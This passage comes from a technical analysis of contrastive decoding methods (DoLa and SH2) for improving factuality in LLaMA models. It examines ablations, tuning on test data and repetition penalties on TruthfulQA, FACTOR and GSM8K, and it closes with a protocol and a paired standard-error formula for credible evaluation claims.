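| 7B, Wikipedia | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 62.2 |
| 13B, News | 61.1 | 53.8 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| 13B, Wikipedia | 62.6 | 54.8 | 65.8 | 66.2 |
| 33B, News | 63.8 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
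| 33B, Wikipedia | 69.5 | 66.1 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| 65B, News | 63.6 | 62.1 | 67.5 | 66.2 |
| 65B, Wikipedia | 72.2 | 67.2 | 73.5 | 72.4 |

Contrasting with randomly chosen layers helped only the 7B model, where it produced 46% of DoLa's gain on News and 28% on Wikipedia. On the larger models, the choice of layer clearly matters, so subtraction alone doesn't explain the gains.

These results don't support DoLa's more specific claim that choosing a new layer for every token brings out facts. A fixed layer did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Random layers may also have done badly because some came from the upper half of the model, which works less well for FACTOR. Choosing layers at random from only the range DoLa uses would separate the benefit of the range from the benefit of choosing by divergence.

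DoLa's rule may often choose the same layer. When Chuang and colleagues let it choose among all even-numbered layers of LLaMA-7B, it picked the word-embedding layer for 76% of ordinary tokens and 36% of tokens in names. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* gives further evidence that the exact rule matters little. On LLaMA-7B, DoLa scored 62.1 on FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, and three rules based on attention scored between 62.0 and 62.6.

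### Settings chosen on the test questions

Chuang and colleagues chose DoLa's range of layers by two-fold validation. They selected the range on one half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. On FACTOR, they used the News and Wikipedia subsets as the two halves.

Two-fold validation largely avoids the bias that comes from picking the setting with the highest score on the full test. If four settings had no real effect and their scores varied independently with a standard error of 1.6 points, the best of them would appear to beat the baseline by about 1.6 points on average. Two-fold validation still relies on labelled questions from the same benchmark, which someone using the model on new questions wouldn't have, and the best range differs between benchmarks.

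Most of DoLa's gain on MC3 doesn't depend on tuning the range of early layers. Chuang and colleagues also tested a variant that considers all the early layers, so nobody has to pick a range. It scored between 30.7 and 31.7 on the four LLaMA models, compared with 19.2 to 24.2 under ordinary scoring and 32.1 to 34.8 for DoLa.

Choosing one exact layer is riskier. On LLaMA-65B, the best layer was 36 on one half of TruthfulQA and 72 on the other, and MC1 fell from 30.8 to 29.3. Results from a two-model contrast are also sensitive to the choice of second model. Chuang and colleagues subtracted each of seven smaller models from LLaMA-33B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy ranged from 27.1% to 34.9%, and only one of the seven beat the 33.8% from ordinary decoding.

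### The repetition penalty

Chuang and colleagues varied the repetition penalty on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning. The penalty improved results for DoLa and, slightly, for the two-model contrast, but worsened them for ordinary decoding.

The penalty alone therefore can't explain DoLa's gains on these tasks, which were 1.0 to 4.0 points on StrategyQA and −0.3 to 2.8 on GSM8K. The penalty seems to correct a problem that the contrast creates. Giving the baseline the same penalty would unfairly favor DoLa. A fair test would run both methods with and without the penalty, choose the best setting for each on separate data, and compare the methods at those settings.

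These results may not hold for generated TruthfulQA answers. Those answers are too short to contain much repetition, and the penalty may mainly affect refusals. Chuang and colleagues don't report a separate test of the penalty on that task.

### SH2 with the contrast turned off

SH2 picks the words in a text that the model finds hardest to predict and adds them to the prompt again. It then contrasts the model's predictions with and without these added words. If $p'$ is the probability with them and $p$ the probability without, each token's score is

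$$s(v) = (1+\alpha)\log p'(v) - \alpha \log p(v)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the contrast, not the plausibility threshold. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the contrast but keeps the longer prompt, so it tests the effect of the added words alone.

On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-7B, the added words alone slightly lowered MC2. The score rose as Kai and colleagues increased the contrast strength $\alpha$, reaching 55.6 at $\alpha = 6$, compared with 41.2 under ordinary scoring. This is good evidence that the contrast causes the MC2 gain. Because MC2 also depends on the scale of the scores, a sweep of MC1 or MC3 would better show whether true answers moved up the ranking.

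The added words don't need to mean anything for some of the gain to appear. Kai and colleagues replaced them with six full stops and kept the contrast:

| Added text | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | Truth and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary decoding | 23.6 | 41.2 | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Hard-to-predict words | 27.9 | 55.6 | 29.7 | 41.5 |
| Six full stops | 27.5 | 48.6 | 25.0 | 22.5 |

The full stops produced about 90% of the MC1 gain and half of the MC2 and MC3 gains, although they contain no facts. On generated answers, they lowered the score by 5 points, while the selected words raised it by 14. The choice of words therefore matters for generated answers but has very little effect on MC1.

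FACTOR gives the opposite result. On its Wikipedia passages, Kai and colleagues set the contrast strength to 0 for LLaMA-7B, so SH2's gain from 58.6 to 63.1 involves no contrast. That 4.5-point gain is larger than the 3.4 points DoLa gained in the same experiments. Across tasks and models, the strength ranges from 0 to 27, and Kai and colleagues don't name a validation set for choosing it, so tuning may have inflated some of SH2's gains.

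*CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for image-and-text models, tests strength more cleanly by raising it from 1 to 3 on one model while keeping the data, random seeds and decoding settings the same.

### A protocol for a credible claim

1. **Choose settings on other data.** Fix the layers, contrast strength, threshold and penalty before running the test, preferably on a different benchmark. Give the baseline a similar amount of tuning.
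2. **Match the baseline.** Use the same prompt, sampling method and length limit. If the new method samples with a constraint, include sampling with that constraint and greedy decoding.
3. **Test the parts alone and together.** Run the constraint and the penalty without the contrast, then run the full method with the contrast strength set to zero.
4. **Replace the weaker predictions.** Try random layers from the same range, or a constant that gives the same share of "Yes" answers or refusals.
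5. **Report paired intervals.** Compare the two methods question by question, and give the number of answers that improved and the number that got worse.

For the last step, let $g$ be the number of answers that changed from wrong to right, $h$ the number that changed from right to wrong, and $n$ the number of questions. The gain and its approximate standard error are

$$\text{gain} = \frac{g-h}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{g+h-\frac{(g-h)^2}{n}}$$

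Suppose a method corrects a model's answers to 100 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and makes 60 correct answers wrong. The gain is 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 7.9. If it corrects 400 answers and makes 360 wrong, the gain is the same, but the interval is from −1.7 to 11.5.
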